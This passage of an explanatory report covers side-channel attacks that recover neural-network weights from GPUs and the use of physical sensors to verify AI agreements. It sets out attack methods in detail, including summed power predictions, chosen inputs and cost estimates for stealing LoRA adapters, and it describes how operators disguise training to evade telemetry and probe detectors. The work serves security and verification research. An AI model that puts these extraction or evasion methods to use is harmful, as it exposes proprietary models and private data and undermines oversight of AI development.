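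The attack on the Orin Nano stopped at the first layer because of the way this GPU multiplies 8-bit numbers. One instruction multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds the products to a running total. In the first layer of the test network, only one of the four products at a time contained data. In later layers all four do, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion candidates instead of 256.

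An attacker who can choose the inputs can set three of the four to zero to isolate one weight. Horvath and colleagues did this on a separate network with a single fully connected layer of 512 neurons. For deeper layers, the attacker would have to find inputs to the whole network that produce zeros in the right places at those layers, which Horvath and colleagues did not test.

### How parallel work hides a weight

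A sensor measures the combined activity of everything near it. Suppose n units on a chip work at the same time, and each causes equally large, independent variations in the signal. A perfect prediction of one unit's signal then has a correlation r of only 1/√n with the total. The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/r². With 100 units, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.1, so the attacker needs about 100 times as many traces. An attacker can overcome this kind of noise by collecting more traces.

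Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, studied a more difficult case. In many AI accelerators, several units receive the same input at the same moment, and each multiplies it by a different weight. The activity of the other units then depends on the same input that the attacker uses to make predictions, so it doesn't average out. Wrong guesses can correlate with the units' total activity better than the right one, and collecting more traces then makes the wrong result look more certain.

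In Brosch and colleagues' noise-free simulations, the correct weight was no longer the top-ranked guess once about 15 units were working in parallel. They then built the circuit on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, and measured its total power draw. Even with 100,000 power traces, they could not recover any weights once eight units were running. They had slowed the chip to 1 MHz to make measuring easier, so a chip at normal speed would probably be harder to attack. An attacker would need a probe small and close enough to pick up only a few units at a time.

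This limit doesn't apply directly to the GPU attacks. In a convolution, the GPU slides the same filter across the whole image, so many threads multiply the same weights by different inputs. Their activity is much closer to independent, which helps explain why an attack with millions of traces worked on the Jetson Nano.

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues exploited this repetition to attack the Tensor Cores of the Jetson Orin Nano, the specialised matrix-multiplication circuits that language models also use. A group of 32 threads, which NVIDIA calls a warp, carries out each Tensor Core instruction together. In the test network, one instruction combined 16 sets of inputs with the weights of eight filters and produced 128 results at once.

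The earlier attack predicted the activity of a single thread, so everything else the GPU did counted as noise. But 16 of the 128 results depend on the same weight. Horvath and colleagues therefore predicted all 16 and added the predictions together:

P = Σ HD(old totalᵢ, new totalᵢ), for i = 1 to 16

HD is the Hamming distance between the old and new values of each total. If all 128 results varied equally and independently, predicting one of them would give a correlation of about √(1/128), or 0.09. Predicting 16 would give √(16/128), or 0.35, and would cut the number of traces needed by a factor of about 16. The real gain is harder to predict because the eight filters share their inputs and other parts of the chip add noise.

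The second improvement uses the weight's reappearance later in the same trace, when the filter reaches another part of the image. Horvath and colleagues added up the predictions for two or three such moments. They also added up the measurements at those moments, squared the sum and correlated it with the summed predictions. Cryptographers developed such attacks, known as higher-order attacks, to defeat a defence that mixes random numbers into a calculation, but here the purpose is to get more information from each trace. With three moments combined, recovering one weight took only about 10,000 traces.

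Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so Horvath and colleagues photographed the chip in infrared to find its processing blocks and placed the probe above them. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The GPU ran at 920 MHz, compared with 625 MHz in the earlier attack.

The paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, compared with the millions needed before. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because *BarraCUDA* also reported an average of 300,000 on this module, although for easier circuits at a slower clock speed. The new attack also depended on chosen inputs, with three of every four set to zero.

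### From small networks to large models

The experiment closest to a modern language model is Horvath and colleagues' radio test on an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion weights. With the antenna a metre away behind glass, they tried to identify one weight in each of three matrices. They assumed that the attacker already knew the seven other weights that the chip processes together with each target weight, which left 5,106 possible values for each target.

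After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. Ranks this high among 5,106 candidates are strong evidence that the signal carries information about the weights. But the attack identified only one of the three weights, even though it was given the neighbouring weights. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting this leakage isn't practical yet.

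An attacker also has less control over the inputs to a language model. An image classifier accepts any numbers the attacker chooses, but a language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. The attacker can choose the tokens but cannot set individual numbers in the embedding to zero. In a proprietary model the table of embeddings is also secret, so the attacker would not know the inputs to the first layer.

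When an attacker cannot choose the inputs, each result on the RTX 4090 depends on eight 16-bit weights, far too many to guess together. Horvath and colleagues suggest a shortcut for an attacker who can hold seven of the eight products constant while varying the other. The attacker then only has to guess the sum of the seven and the one remaining weight, about 2⁴⁴, or 18 trillion, combinations per weight. They add that holding the products constant in a language model might require a technique such as disturbing the chip with a laser, which may not be very practical.

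The number of weights is the most obvious obstacle, though it may not be the most lasting one. At five minutes per weight, recovering a billion weights would take about 9,500 years of computing on one machine, and a trillion would take a thousand times longer. If better methods cut the traces needed per weight from 300,000 to 10,000, and computing time fell in proportion, a billion weights would take a little over 300 years on one machine, or about a year on 300 machines, which a state could afford.

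Physical access is a harder obstacle. A data-centre GPU has many more processing blocks than a Jetson. Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker would have to find the active blocks and, for a very large network, place several probes over the chip at once. The heatsink would be in the way, and operators spread the largest models across many GPUs. None of these experiments recovered a weight from a data-centre GPU, and on any GPU the attacks have reached only the first layer or two. An attack on a large model would have to stay accurate through dozens of layers, because an error in one would spoil the attacker's predictions for the next.

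But an attacker may not need all the weights. Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, so only the added weights are secret. For each large matrix it adapts, LoRA trains two narrow matrices and adds their product to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. If the narrow matrices are each 8 numbers wide, a common choice, they contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. At five minutes per weight, one machine could recover them in about 228 days, and 100 machines in a little over two days.

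The attacker would also know the model's architecture and embeddings, because the base model is public. The adapter could be the most valuable part of the system, since it contains what the company added. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that models fine-tuned on small, sensitive datasets, such as medical records, can retain parts of that data, so a stolen adapter might expose private data as well as trade secrets.

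Horvath and colleagues did not extract an adapter, and the calculation above assumes that their near-field attack would work as well on a language model as on a small image classifier. An adapter usually covers many matrices and can total millions of weights. Operators can also merge the adapter into the base model before running the model, which slightly changes nearly every weight in the matrices the adapter covers. The attacker would then have to detect those small changes instead of reading a short list of new numbers.

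The strongest defences, masking and shuffling, slow the chip down. Masking mixes fresh random numbers into each calculation, so the attacker can no longer predict the intermediate values. Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications from run to run, so a given weight no longer appears at a fixed moment in the trace. Metal shielding would block the radio leakage without changing the calculation, but it does little against someone who can open the device.

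The most exposed models are probably those in products that customers own, such as cameras, drones and cars. They are small, they run on chips like those in these experiments, and an attacker can buy a device and measure it for as long as necessary. When Horvath and colleagues reported the *BarraCUDA* attack to NVIDIA, the company recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access. Data centres can do that, but manufacturers can't control who has physical access to the cameras they have sold.

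## Why would an inspector want physical signals instead of the chip's own reports?

Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size without the other's approval. Both may still use their AI chips for everything else, such as running finished models for customers. Each government needs a way to check that the other isn't training a forbidden model on those chips.

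*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares inspecting AI training with nuclear inspection. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs if they run for longer and in a different configuration. Similarly, a harmless AI training run and a dangerous one need the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data. Under the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons can use nuclear power while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that they aren't making bombs.

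Shavit assumes that the operator is a "covert adversary", which breaks the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without making it impossible, as long as they are likely enough to catch it. They also have to keep costs down and avoid exposing the operator's weights, data and training methods.

Shavit's plan relied on chip firmware and operators' records instead of sensors. The firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, would occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. The operator would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and re-run parts of the recorded training to see whether it produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards to prevent secret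 stockpiles.

The plan works only if the firmware saves accurate copies. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit warned that many lacked the necessary security features and might never get them. Sensors are attractive partly because an inspector could attach them to chips already in use.

### Declared and undeclared work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked at rules for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They divided the inspector's job into four checks:

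- The declared work really happened as the operator described it.
- The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- The known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work.
- The operator has no hidden data centres.

Analogue sensors, such as power meters, mainly help inspectors detect undeclared work in known data centres. They can't reveal data centres the inspector doesn't know about. A power meter also can't confirm that the declared work really ran, as Kimpson and colleagues point out in their study of covert compute. An inspector would have to check this another way, for example by re-running random parts of the work on a computer that both sides trust.

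Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | What the inspector relies on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records that chips make of their own work | Hackers may break the features, and a rival country may have made the chips |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips send each other | Tapping all the traffic would require redesigned hardware |
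| Analogue sensors | Physical measurements, combined with re-running declared work | Measurements give only a rough idea of the computation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions in employees' answers | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

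According to Baker and colleagues, any single layer could verify compliance if it were complete, and several layers would make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, an operator needs engineers to tamper with chips, and one of them might talk. The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, so a large secret project would be hard to hide from everyone involved. But AI may reduce the number of people needed. Baker and colleagues also expect operators to find ways around both chip features and external devices until the technology improves considerably.

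The inspector uses physical sensors to estimate how much work the chips did, then checks whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. In the simplest version, electricity meters on the servers show how long the chips were active.

Take an invented cluster of 1,000 chips that was busy for 100 hours, which makes 100,000 chip-hours. Each chip can do at most 2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the operator declares work that needed 8 × 10²² operations. If efficient software reaches half of the chips' maximum speed, the declared work should have taken:

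8 × 10²² / (2 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 80,000 chip-hours

If the declared work seems to account for only 80,000 of an operator's 100,000 chip-hours, the operator has to explain the other 20,000. It may have been cheating, or its software may have run the chips at only 40% of their maximum speed, in which case the declared work took all 100,000. Chips run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their maximum speed, depending on the work and the software, so this uncertainty can be large. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could help honest operators improve their software.

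An inspector could instead estimate the number of operations from the power the chips drew, or check whether the pattern of the signal matches the declared work. An operator might be able to defeat the pattern check by doing the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping its usual pattern, which would leave time for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues say inspectors need to find out whether this is possible.

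In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart had the United States and China in mind and assumed that a government would try to cheat. They were more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips than about recognising training from power draw. To limit the connections, inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones, perhaps 1 megabit per second, to everything outside it.

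Bandwidth limits would hinder training but still allow inference, because inference sends out only short pieces of text, while chips training a model together typically exchange an update for every weight. For a model with 405 billion weights and 16-bit updates, one exchange takes about 16 seconds over a typical data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second, but 75 days at 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could check the cables with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart warn that new methods of training across slow connections could make the limits useless.

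Power meters have a simpler use in an emergency. If governments agreed to switch off their AI chips temporarily, a meter could show that a data centre was drawing too little power to run them, provided the inspector knew about any generators on site.

### Why not trust the chip's own readings?

NVIDIA's GPUs already report their power draw, temperature, clock speed and data traffic through an interface called NVML, which updates tens of times a second. These readings, known as on-chip telemetry, require no new equipment and reveal little about the model. According to Kimpson and colleagues, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used telemetry to identify training with about 98% accuracy, although detection fell to 43% against the hardest disguise.

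But the inspector reads telemetry through the operator's software, as with performance counters. The operator could therefore make up readings or replay old ones, as Gargiulo and Kulp explain. For example, it could record an hour of telemetry while a GPU ran a permitted chatbot, then send that recording the next day while the GPU trained a forbidden model. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the recording comes from real inference.

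A chip could sign its readings with a secret key built into the hardware, so that the inspector could check that each reading came from that chip. A time stamp or a fresh random number in each message would let the inspector detect old readings that had been sent again. But the inspector would have to be sure that the operator hadn't extracted the key or changed the firmware that takes the readings. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in their study of covert compute that this kind of protected telemetry does not yet exist.

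Developing chips whose reports an inspector can trust may take a long time. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, although the module had a high security certification. Manufacturers often can't repair flaws in hardware after they sell it. Replacing 4 million H100 data-centre GPUs at about $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between rivals, the inspector may also distrust the company that designed the chips, which could be helping the operator.

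A verifier's own sensor avoids these problems because its measurements don't pass through the operator's chips or software. To mislead the verifier, the operator has to change what the chip physically does, which usually slows the hidden work down. However, such a sensor measures fewer quantities than telemetry does. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe measures only current, but it takes readings hundreds of thousands of times more often than telemetry updates.

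A verifier who relies on physical signals has to protect the sensor and everything around it. An operator could run a hidden power cable past the meter or switch on an unmetered generator. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the measured power with the site's heat and cooling, since electricity that bypasses the meter still heats the building. They also suggest enclosures that reveal tampering, which inspectors would check at random.

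Access may be the harder condition to meet. To measure each chip's power precisely, inspectors might have to redesign the servers and put a device between every chip and its power supply. NVIDIA was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so this could mean producing and installing millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. In their study of data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues expect that realistic agreements will rarely allow inspectors to measure so close to the GPU, so they studied a meter for the whole building.

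The operator also has reason to distrust the sensor, which could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose a simple design with no internet connection, which both sides examine. Inspectors could read the data on site with the owner present, as the IAEA does with its own instruments.

These precautions would not make sensors perfectly secure, and Baker and colleagues note that specialised security devices also have a poor record. A sensor is still easier to secure than a GPU, because its designers don't have to trade security for speed. The verifier can also build sensors through a supply chain it trusts and replace a faulty one without replacing the GPU.

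### Two ways to read the signal

Inspectors also need a way to decide which signals are suspicious. The usual approach is to train a classifier, much as the attackers in earlier sections did. Inspectors run examples of permitted and forbidden work on their own GPUs, train the classifier on the recorded signals, and then apply it to the operator's GPUs. The operator doesn't have to reveal any code or describe its work, but the classifier has to handle hardware and software it wasn't trained on. It may also miss tricks that the inspectors didn't think of.

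To make such tricks harder, Scher and Thiergart suggested a signature check, which records the permitted work on the operator's own machines. While the operator runs an approved model, an inspector reads the code to confirm that the chips are doing inference and records their power draw. Afterwards, the inspector needs only the power signal, and returns to read the code again if the signal departs too far from the recording.

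As Kimpson points out, an operator trying to fool a classifier only has to make training look like something else. Passing a signature check should be harder, because the hidden work has to look like the specific work the operator declared.

An alarm from a signature check also gives less information. It means that the chip did something undeclared, which could be forbidden training, a weather simulation or a new version of a permitted model. The agreement would therefore have to require operators to declare everything they run. A company that changes its software every week would have to let inspectors back in every week or put up with many alarms.

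The check works only if the operator is honest while the recording is made. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to be sure that the code they read is the code that is running. If the operator hides some training in the recording, the check will accept the same training later. Reading the code also exposes some of the operator's most valuable secrets. To limit the risk of leaks, Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors from a neutral party, or inspectors who live on the site and have little contact with their home country.

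Kimpson likens the recording to the template in some proposals for verifying nuclear warheads. Inspectors measure the radiation from one warhead they accept as genuine, then compare other warheads with that measurement. The hard part is showing that the first warhead is genuine.

Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the verifier would run the declared work on its own copy of the operator's hardware and record the signal as the reference. The operator could not then corrupt the recording, but the signal would have to be similar enough on both sets of machines. The operator would also have to let the verifier run the operator's code, probably on a secured computer that neither side could use to copy the code.

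Scher and Thiergart rated the signature check highly feasible and thought it would take less than two years to develop. Kimpson found no earlier experiment testing the check with an off-chip signal, so Scher and Thiergart were mostly judging the idea.

### Where the idea has worked before

The signature check resembles older ways of protecting simple devices. DARPA's 2015 programme, Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security (LADS), pursued a similar idea. EMMA, which Sehatbakhsh and colleagues introduced in 2019, checks a small device's hardware and software using its electromagnetic emissions. A controller in a factory or a medical device usually runs a few programs repeatedly, so its normal signal is fairly easy to define, whereas a data-centre GPU may run many models for thousands of customers in a day.

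In 2023, another team, led by Rui Xiao, published MagTracer, which applies the idea to GPUs. It detects cryptojacking (using someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency without permission) from the magnetic field around the GPU. Four of MagTracer's five authors later worked on the antenna attack that recovers a network's architecture from across a room, so they have used GPU leaks for both defense and attack.

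MagTracer is designed to detect intruders who secretly mine cryptocurrency on someone else's machine. The machine's owner wants to find the mining and has no reason to interfere with the sensor or help the intruder disguise the signal. In an AI inspection, the owner is the suspect and can test disguises on its own chips for months.

Supercomputers are closer to AI data centres in size. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) and *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (Köhler and colleagues, 2021) identified the programs running on them from their power draw. Scher and Thiergart cite both as reasons to think the signature check could work, but Kimpson points out that both assumed an operator who wasn't trying to hide anything. The studies therefore show that ordinary programs have recognisable signals, but not that a government would struggle to imitate those signals.

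### Who is working on it

The people who study sensors for AI agreements form a small, overlapping group. Scher and Thiergart wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Mauricio Baker and Gabriel Kulp wrote theirs while at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Baker has since moved to Oxford and worked on both studies of power draw with Kimpson, who is at the University of Melbourne and had support from MATS, a programme that trains and funds AI safety researchers. Kulp worked with Simone Gargiulo, whose research Pivotal Research supported.

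The company Amodo Design hosts GPUs fitted with measuring equipment for researchers. Kimpson's experiments and Gargiulo and Kulp's both used an Amodo-hosted NVIDIA H200 NVL and the same type of current probe. This makes their results easier to compare, but a finding that appears in both may not hold for other GPUs.

Academic hardware-security researchers have also begun working on verification, though so far mostly on the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. One co-author, Shivam Bhasin of Nanyang Technological University, also worked with Batina on recovering weights from microcontrollers. The paper discusses chips that could prove how much computation a training run used, which other chips they were connected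 to or where they were, and chips that would stop working without a licence. According to the paper, protecting such chips from tampering by a state still needs a lot of research.

Analogue sensors for AI chips still appear to be only a proposal, with no agreement or official inspection scheme using them. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 for a time required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the rule relied on the developers' own figures. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed the design of suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures as open problems and called for pilot projects with volunteer companies. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote in 2026 that inspectors would need new regulation before they could use a probe like theirs.

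## Can one GPU's signals tell training from inference?

On a single GPU, a detector can usually tell training from inference if the operator isn't trying to hide the training. Researchers showed this twice in 2026, once with readings the chip reports about itself and once with a probe on its power cable. When the operator disguises the training, the detector's success depends on the disguise and on whether the detector was trained on similar disguises.

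*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) reports how well on-chip telemetry works. Gargiulo and Kulp reported the probe results in September.

| | Telemetry study | Probe study |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine readings from the chip | Current in the power cable |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million |
| GPUs | Nine NVIDIA types | One H200 NVL |
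| Recordings | 1,404 runs | 930 honest traces, 680 disguised |
| Length of recording per decision | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Largest model trained | 70 billion weights | 21 billion weights |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |

The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. The telemetry classifier detected only whether a GPU was training, while the probe detector had to distinguish between training, inference and work unrelated to AI.

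### Nine readings a second apart

Rahman and Tajdari logged how busy the GPU's processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the rest of the computer. Collecting these readings doesn't noticeably slow the GPU, but more detailed monitoring does. They report that WAVE, a system that identifies inference work from low-level performance counters, makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long.

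Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other workloads, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining or video rendering. The GPUs ranged from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre model.

To identify training, a classifier needs to track how a chip's activity changes over time, because a single snapshot isn't enough. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it moved to or from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. Prefill, when a language model processes its prompt, sometimes matched training almost exactly.

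Rahman and Tajdari cut each run into 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers, called features, for each window, including the average power draw, the growth in memory use, and whether the power rose and fell at regular intervals. They gave the features to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the power pattern repeats strongly enough. The trees train on different random parts of the data, so they make different mistakes.

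For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari propose running two forest classifiers in sequence. The first identifies whether the workload is AI. If it is, the second classifies it as training or inference, ignoring the absolute levels of power draw and memory use. This makes it harder for an operator to disguise training as inference by matching the power draw of a familiar chatbot.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. These figures must include disguised training, because they cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, although the paper presents them as a baseline before any disguises. On undisguised workloads alone, the classifier averaged 97.6% when Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a workload they had left out of its training data.

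A false-alarm rate of 3% is high for an inspector with many GPUs to check. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs and 100 are secretly training, the classifier would flag about 99 of those 100, but also about 300 of the other 9,900, so about three in four alarms would be false. Watching each GPU for longer would reduce random errors, but the classifier would keep flagging any kind of inference that really does look like training. An inspector could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but would then miss more training.

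How well the classifier works on a new type of GPU depends on which types it was trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight types and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate every time. When they trained it on one data-centre GPU and tested it on another, it was more than 90% accurate. But classifiers trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. An inspector could avoid this problem by collecting examples from many types of GPU. The figures above 99% are probably somewhat too high, because the classifier was probably trained on many of the same workloads running on the other eight types.

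Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the inspector an advantage. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. An operator can spread that energy use over time or across chips but can't avoid it. However, the inspector sees only the energy and doesn't know how much text the chip processed, so a GPU that uses three times as much energy could be training or could be running the model on three times as much text. The inspector therefore also needs independent evidence of how much inference the operator did.

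### The dip in the current

Gargiulo and Kulp had one signal instead of nine. Their probe registers only changes in current faster than about 34 cycles per second, so it can't show how much power the GPU draws overall. It does show how strongly the current fluctuates, and the fluctuations differ between the phases of training.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 families of open language models with between 4 and 21 billion weights. They ran inference and three kinds of training on each family: LoRA, full fine-tuning (which updates every weight) and gradient accumulation (which processes several small batches before each update). They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying data and an idle GPU. They recorded each combination ten times and reloaded the model before each recording.

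The optimizer update makes training easiest to recognise, and a rough calculation shows why memory speed limits it. Suppose that a model has 8 billion weights and trains with Adam, a widely used optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight. For each weight, the chip reads the weight, its gradient (the result of the backward pass) and the two averages. It then writes back the new weight and the new averages. If each of these seven numbers takes 2 bytes, the total is:

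8 × 10⁹ × 7 × 2 = 112 × 10⁹ bytes

An H200's memory can move about 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so moving the data for the update takes at least 23 milliseconds. At around 15 operations per weight, the arithmetic would take only about 2 milliseconds at the chip's full speed. Most of the chip's arithmetic circuits are therefore idle during the update, waiting for data, and the current is quieter than in the forward and backward passes before and after it.

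An idle chip is also quiet, but its signal has a different mix of frequencies from the dip during an optimizer update. The idle signal is mostly high-frequency noise and a steady tone at 500,000 cycles per second, while the signal during an update is mostly at low frequencies. A detector can therefore tell a memory-bound chip from an idle one.

Gargiulo and Kulp's detector also uses two random forests in sequence, one to separate AI from other work and one to separate training from inference. It calculates 30 features from each five-second trace. Of these, 22 describe how the signal is divided among frequencies. The other eight describe its pattern over time, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the trace is quiet. None of the 30 depends on the absolute strength of the signal.

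The detector might learn to recognise individual models instead of training in general. To guard against this, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the model families into five groups, trained the detector on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every group. The detector labelled 97% of traces correctly. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%, because 510 of the 930 traces came from training.

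Accuracy can look good even when a detector does badly on the smaller classes, so Gargiulo and Kulp also calculated a macro-averaged F1 score. Precision is the share of traces given a label that really belong to that class, and recall is the share of the class that the detector finds. For each class, the two combine as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector's macro average was 0.955, where 1 is perfect. This average gives training, inference and non-AI work equal weight, so the high score doesn't come just from the large number of training traces.

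### Why a slower sensor works almost as well

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested whether they needed 10 million readings a second. They thinned out their honest recordings in steps and retrained the detector each time. It was 96.1% accurate at about 305,000 readings a second and 94.6% accurate at 38,000, one 256th of the original rate. Accuracy was lower at 76,000 (92.1%) than at 38,000, so differences of two or three percentage points are probably partly chance.

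In every phase of training and in inference, more than 98% of the signal's strength typically lies below 20,000 cycles per second, so a sensor taking 38,000 readings a second captures nearly all of it. The phases differ most below 200 cycles per second, which suggests that an even slower sensor might work.

Slower sensors are cheaper and produce less data, which matters to an inspector monitoring thousands of GPUs. They also reveal less about the model, although 38,000 readings a second is not far below the rate of Maia and colleagues' $3 sensor.

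### When the operator disguises the training

An operator who wants to hide training can change how the chip does the work. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new ways to fool the latest version of the classifier and then retrained it on the results. They ended up with 20 families of methods for disguising training.

The table groups the disguises by type. The first column of figures is for a classifier trained only on undisguised workloads. The second is for a classifier trained on disguises, but none of the type it was tested on.

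| Type of disguise | Detected after training on honest work only | Detected after training on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip looks | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating non-AI work | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Making training look like inference | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
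| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier, full fine-tuning | not tested | 87% |
| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier, LoRA | not tested | 43% |

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Unfamiliar disguises matter more, because an operator will try to invent one the inspector hasn't thought of. The retrained classifier detected an average of 95.2% of training across the 18 disguise families that didn't exploit knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% across all 20. But detection was below 90% for five families, and one of the simplest, from the first round, escaped about 40% of the time.

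The test may also be easier for the inspector than a real contest. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one way of changing how busy the chip looks, the classifier could still learn from five others of the same type. A real operator might invent a type of disguise that isn't in the collection. Rahman and Tajdari also built all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard tool for writing AI software, and didn't test an operator who writes custom low-level GPU code.

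In the last round, the operator could study the classifier's inner workings, and its disguises evaded the previous version up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this level of access a disaster scenario, comparable to an operator stealing the classifier from the inspectors. But it might be normal in an agreement between rival governments, because a government accused of cheating would probably reject the verdict of software it hadn't been allowed to examine. The 43% and 87% detection rates may therefore be a better guide to a real inspection than the 95% average.

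Hiding training from one sensor can make it more visible to another. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. The two rose and fell together when the work was undisguised, and the wall reading was 68 to 80 watts higher for undisguised AI and scientific work. Some disguises widened that gap to 180 to 230 watts because they made the computer's main processor work much harder. An inspector with both readings could notice the difference.

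All of these results assume that the telemetry is genuine, which an inspector can't yet guarantee when the operator controls the software. For this reason, a follow-up to an earlier telemetry classifier will use physical sensors, according to *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project page on the research-funding site Manifund.

### Disguises against the probe

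Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to disguise training on all 17 model families and made 680 recordings. One breaks up the optimizer update, another slows the chip down, a third mixes full training with inference, and a fourth mixes LoRA training with inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp trained three versions of the detector. The first learned only from honest work. The second also learned from three of the disguises, and they tested it on the fourth. The third learned from all four disguises, but they tested it on model families it had no recordings of. The figures are the share of training each version detected, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which reflect how much the results varied between model families.

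| Disguise | Honest work only | Unfamiliar disguise | Unfamiliar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

For three of the disguises, the second version caught at least 99% of training without any examples of that disguise. The third version's results suggest that a new disguise is a bigger problem for the detector than a new model. But none of the versions was tested on both at once, and an inspector would probably face both with a company's secret model.

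In the disguised LoRA recordings, an optimizer update took roughly 50 milliseconds, about 1% of the five-second trace. The random forests use features of the whole trace, so such a short event barely changes those features.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for a single deep dip anywhere in the trace. The detector measures how strongly the current fluctuates, averages this over every 20-millisecond stretch, and compares the lowest average with the typical level for the trace:

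dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median level)

If the typical level is 100 and the lowest average is 32, the dip depth is 0.68, the median for disguised LoRA training. The forward and backward passes are fairly steady and give values near 0. The rule changes the forests' label from inference to training if the trace contains a deep enough dip and most of the signal during the dip is below 10,000 cycles per second. The frequency condition keeps the rule from counting an idle moment as an update.

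With this rule, the detector caught at least 98% of the disguised LoRA training. However, Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule specifically for that disguise, after seeing that the forests often missed it, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would catch a disguise nobody had anticipated. An operator who knew about the rule would also try to get around it, and Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test that. Kimpson and colleagues fairly describe the probe's detection as robust against many disguises but not all.

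The rule can also cause false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp set the required dip depth just high enough that none of their honest inference or non-AI recordings triggered it. When they set the depth on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule added 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. A detector that checked one GPU every five seconds would make 17,280 decisions a day, so an increase of 2.5 percentage points would mean 432 extra false alarms. An inspector would have to look for repeated dips over a longer period before acting.

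### What hiding costs

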